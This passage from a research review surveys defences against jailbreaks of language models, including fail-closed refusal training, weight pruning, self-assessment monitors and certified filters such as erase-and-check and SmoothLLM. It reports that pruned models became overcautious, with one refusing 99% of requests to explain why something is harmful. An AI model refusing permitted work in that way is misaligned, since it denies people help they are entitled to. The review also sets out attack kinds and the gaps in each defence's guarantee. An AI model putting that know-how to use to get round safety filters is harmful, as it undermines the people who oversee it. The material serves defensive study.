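Anthropic has also automated part of its testing, aiming for a system that could find attacks on its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on October 6, after a comparison with reward programmes that ran from April to September. Automated tools had helped to break the earlier system, so automated testing addresses a known weakness of relying on human testers.

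Another safeguard, in use since June, has the protected model assess its own conversations. After each reply, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude assesses whether the conversation was potentially harmful. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the probe and classifier refused, which would be a bigger problem for blocking conversations than for choosing which ones to review. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it can't stop the first harmful answer. The model has also just read the attacker's text, so an edit that prevented a refusal might distort the assessment too.

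## Training and certifying refusals that survive edits

A test can show that a refusal survived the edits tried, but not that it will survive others. Some researchers therefore train models to refuse by more than one internal route, and others try to prove that no edit of a certain kind can get past a filter.

### Refusals that do not depend on one direction

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that current models "fail open", meaning that they comply with harmful requests when their refusal mechanism fails. Removing the refusal direction from four models raised the share of harmful prompts that drew harmful replies from 2.5% or less to between 60% and 92%. Six kinds of attack also weakened the signal along this direction, by up to 83%.

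Another experiment tested whether the weaker signal causes the failure. In one version of Gemma 2 9B, an attack that scrambles word order succeeded 82% of the time and weakened the signal by 96%. Restoring the signal stopped the attack completely, while adding a random vector of the same size left the success rate at 80%. Testing harmless prompts would have been a useful second control, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse those too.

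Coalson and Hong's remedy is to train the model to refuse without the directions it already uses. The training repeats three steps ten times:

1. Search the current model for a refusal direction.
2. Remove this direction, together with all those found in earlier rounds, from every layer and token position while the model processes harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful prompts anyway. On harmless prompts, leave the activations alone and penalise any departure from the original model's output.

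The removal in step 2 changes each activation h to

h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far. If the first two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), they span the plane of the first two coordinates, and (3, 4, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5). The model can't fall back on any mixture of the old directions, so it has to learn another way to refuse.

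Coalson and Hong trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B in this way. They compared the results with four other training methods:

- augmented refusal training uses example replies that begin to comply and then refuse;
- CAT trains against worst-case changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens;
- LAT trains against worst-case changes to activations inside the model;
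- DeepRefusal removes a single refusal direction at random layers and positions, and also practises on prefills.

The table averages the results over the five models. Three of the six attacks searched for new prompts against each trained model, which is a harder test than reusing old prompts. Alpaca is a set of everyday instructions.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest safe prompts answered | Alpaca prompts answered |
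|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 96.8% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% |

Fail-closed training blocked slightly more attacks than LAT, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.051). Its advantage was clearer on safe prompts that sound harmful. However, its training data included 200 XSTest prompts and the test used 50 others, so some of this advantage may come from training on very similar prompts.

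The averages also hide some failures. The word-scrambling attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed Gemma 2 9B, but never against the LAT version. When the first 5 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, the fail-closed Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 83.5–87.5% of prompts, although prefills seldom worked on the two Gemma models or Qwen. An attack that tries up to 7,200 random variations of a prompt succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama 2 7B, down from 98%, and on 12% to Gemma 2 2B, down from 82%.

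In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised harmful replies from 0% to 1%. When Coalson and Hong removed only the newest direction in each training round, the same test raised harmful replies to 97%. Removing the old directions together during training therefore seems essential to the method.

The 1% figure also means that the finished model can refuse without any of the ten directions. Coalson and Hong did not identify what it uses instead, and the last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts. The final refusals may depend on something their linear method can't find, although they describe the result as several independent refusal directions. When a single direction chosen by optimisation was removed, the finished model still gave harmful replies to 17% of prompts, compared with 93% for the original model.

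### Making a flip less useful

Even a model that complies may be unable to give much help. In April 2026, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, reported that harmful replies depend on a small set of weights that ordinary replies mostly don't need. They gave each weight w the score

I = w × ∂L/∂w

where L measures how improbable the model finds a harmful reply. Setting w to zero changes L by about −I. If w is 0.5 and the gradient ∂L/∂w is −0.2, then I is −0.1, and removing the weight raises L by about 0.1, which makes the harmful reply less likely.

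Orgad and colleagues zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for everyday instructions. This pruning removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

In their strongest test, the researchers disabled each model's refusals and also supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Pruning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pruned Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.13 and the pruned 32B version scored 0.46. Many of the replies were incoherent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing weights chosen using only malware examples also reduced harmful replies about other subjects, such as hate speech and physical harm.

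The weights for harmful replies are more spread out across layers than those for refusal. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusals. In both Qwen models, pruning the harmful-reply weights in any consecutive half of the layers was not enough to disable harmful replies.

Safety training may help separate these weights from the rest. Among successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, only those trained on preferences between replies could be pruned to give fewer harmful replies without relying on refusal. Safety training may therefore affect more than the opening tokens that Qi and colleagues studied.

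These results change what a flip costs. If an edit produces a flip with probability f, and the resulting reply has average harmfulness s, the expected harm per attempt is

f × s

Refusal training and external classifiers reduce f, whereas pruning reduces s. On this measure, the drop in Llama's score has about the same effect as halving the number of flips. But answers that average 0.35 may include some that are fully useful, and an attacker can keep trying until they get one.

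Pruning also made the models overcautious. Qwen2.5 14B refused 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful, up from 1%, although it could still explain when given an opening to continue. Llama remained vulnerable to prompts containing hundreds of invented harmful exchanges, and its score at 256 exchanges fell only from 0.43 to 0.24. Anyone with the weights can also undo part of the pruning, since training on 30 harmful examples restored some of the lost ability. Orgad and colleagues present the work as insight into how models produce harmful text, not as a defence ready for use.

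### A proof for added tokens

Neither of these training methods guarantees that a refusal will survive an edit. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee for an external filter called erase-and-check. It runs a classifier on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. The proof is short:

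1. Suppose that the classifier flags the original request P.
2. An attacker adds at most d tokens to P, which gives P′.
3. Erase-and-check tries every way of erasing up to d tokens from P′. One of these erases exactly the added tokens and leaves P.
4. The classifier flags P, so erase-and-check blocks P′.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the added tokens, so it also applies to attacks nobody has invented yet. It assumes the classifier gives the same verdict on P every time. If the verdict varies, the chance of blocking P′ is at least the chance of flagging P.

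The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the classifier's detection rate on unedited requests. On the AdvBench test set, Llama 2 used as a classifier detected 92% of 520 requests, and DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, detected all of the 120 it was tested on. With only 120 requests, DistilBERT's true miss rate could still be about 2.5%. The guarantee is weaker for kinds of request that the classifier detects less often. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 15% of the indirectly worded requests in Karne's experiment, so erase-and-check with that classifier would guarantee detection of 15% of them.

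The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a received prompt of 30 tokens with up to three erased, the numbers are:

| Possible positions of added tokens | Checks |
|---|---|
| At the end | 4 |
| In one block anywhere | 88 |
| Separately, anywhere | 4,526 |

The last figure counts the prompt itself and every choice of one, two or three tokens to erase:

1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526

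Allowing up to six erasures raises the number of checks to 768,212. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt with up to two scattered erasures and 28 seconds with up to six. Erasing up to 20 scattered tokens from a 50-token prompt would require more than 47 trillion checks, but 21 are enough if the adversarial tokens all come at the end, as in many automated attacks.

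### Replaced words and false alarms

The proof covers only additions. Suppose someone replaces "threatening" in the request "a letter threatening my neighbour" with a milder word that keeps the meaning. Erasing the new word leaves "a letter my neighbour", and no erasure can restore "threatening", so the original request is not among the versions checked and step 3 fails. The same happens with a paraphrase or a cipher. The classifier may still flag one of the versions, and training it to score paraphrases alike may help, but the proof no longer guarantees that the request will be flagged.

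More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 0.4% for four checks, 8% for 88 and 99% for 4,526. The real increase is smaller because the shortened versions resemble one another. With erasures at the end, both classifiers accepted more than 97% of harmless prompts. When the erased block could be anywhere, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, but DistilBERT still accepted at least 98%, probably because it had trained on shortened harmless prompts. The test was easy, since the harmless prompts included questions about solar energy and Marie Curie.

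Erase-and-check would raise some false alarms even with a perfect classifier. "Explain why nobody should write a letter threatening a neighbour" is harmless, but erasing the first four words leaves a request for the letter. A perfect classifier would flag that shortened version, so erase-and-check would block the harmless original. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, this is an invariance error. It follows from the guarantee, which requires erase-and-check to block a harmful request after any small addition, even one that makes the request harmless.

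### Random changes and a majority vote

*SmoothLLM* (2023) uses random smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on every copy and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. It works best against meaningless strings found by an automated search, because changing a few characters often makes them ineffective.

Its guarantee assumes that an added string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one randomly changed copy. With N copies, the probability that it fails on at least half of them is

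Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where the sum runs over every t from N/2, rounded up, to N. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives a 99.4% chance of stopping the attack. An α of 0.3 gives only 15%, so the vote makes a defence that usually works more reliable and one that usually fails even worse.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B and found that it rarely holds. The success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, without reaching zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

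0.292e⁻⁰·³⁷⁶ᵏ + 0.013

which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. In their example, k is 6 and ε is 0.05, and *SmoothLLM* changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that ends in a 100-character attack string. At least six changes fall within the string about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. But ε comes from measurements of known attacks, so a new attack that tolerates more changes would invalidate the result.

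Erase-and-check needs no assumption about how fragile an attack is. It labels a prompt harmful if even one shortened version is flagged, because attackers want to make harmful text look harmless and have little reason to do the opposite. Kumar and colleagues showed that requiring a majority of the shortened versions to be flagged would limit the guarantee to at most d/2 tokens added at the end.

### Guarantees against replaced tokens

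Smoothing can cover replaced words if the operator applies it to a classifier. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyse a classifier that reads a prompt after each token has been hidden with probability β. Suppose it flags the original request with probability p. If an attacker replaces d tokens, the random hiding covers all of them with probability βᵈ, and the classifier then sees nothing that distinguishes the edited prompt from the original. It therefore still flags the edited prompt with probability of at least

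p − (1 − βᵈ)

If p is 0.95 and β is 0.9, the bound is 0.54 for five replaced tokens and 0.48 for six. With a threshold of 0.5, the guarantee therefore covers any five replacements. But the classifier has to recognise harm 95% of the time from about a tenth of the prompt. Hiding only half the tokens lowers the bound for a single replacement to 0.45, so the guarantee no longer covers any replacements.

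The measured guarantees are small. Chen and colleagues used random replacement instead of hiding, and certified a classifier based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. The average was 6.41 for a classifier based on Llama 3 8B when the attacker could change only a region at the end. A paraphrase of a whole sentence usually changes more tokens than either guarantee covers.

Their attack experiments show why a proof is useful even when it covers so little. An automated search with full access to the system reduced refusals to between 0% and 2% under four defences that use no randomness. With *SmoothLLM*, the models still refused 62% to 68% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of real robustness, because its random changes make it harder for the search to identify which edits help, so it may miss attacks that would work.

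### Tests with readable attacks

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) later tested erase-and-check and *SmoothLLM* against attacks that their guarantees don't cover. The tests used 100 publicly available attack prompts, written in fluent language, on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. With no defence, four models resisted every prompt, while Phi-4 failed on 24 and Granite 4.1 on 56. Average attack success was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with *SmoothLLM* and 13.2% with erase-and-check.

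Changing a few characters doesn't change the meaning of a role-play scenario, and erasing its last words doesn't uncover a plain request. Erase-and-check gave the same success rate whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. For every prompt, the classifier flagged either all the shortened versions or none.

The data give less support to Pratap and colleagues' other conclusion, that defences can make models less safe. The difference between *SmoothLLM* and no defence is 11 successes in 600 attempts, which could easily be chance. The largest increase in attack success, from 24% to 38% in Phi-4, fits the arithmetic of the majority vote, but it may also be chance, since it is the largest of 30 comparisons. With erase-and-check, attack success in DeepSeek-R1 32B rose from 0% to 11%, but a filter that only blocks prompts can't cause an attack to succeed. The rise must come from variation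 between replies or a fault in the set-up.

Erase-and-check can also fail against attacks that add text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded against it 12.4% of the time. The classifier may have missed the original request, or the suffix may have exceeded d tokens, and the proof covers neither case.

A newer kind of guarantee applies to the average over many requests, not to each one. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits how often a language model used as a filter misses attacks drawn from a fixed mixture. The guarantee may not hold if the mixture changes, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the filter, such as someone who keeps editing a refused request until it succeeds.
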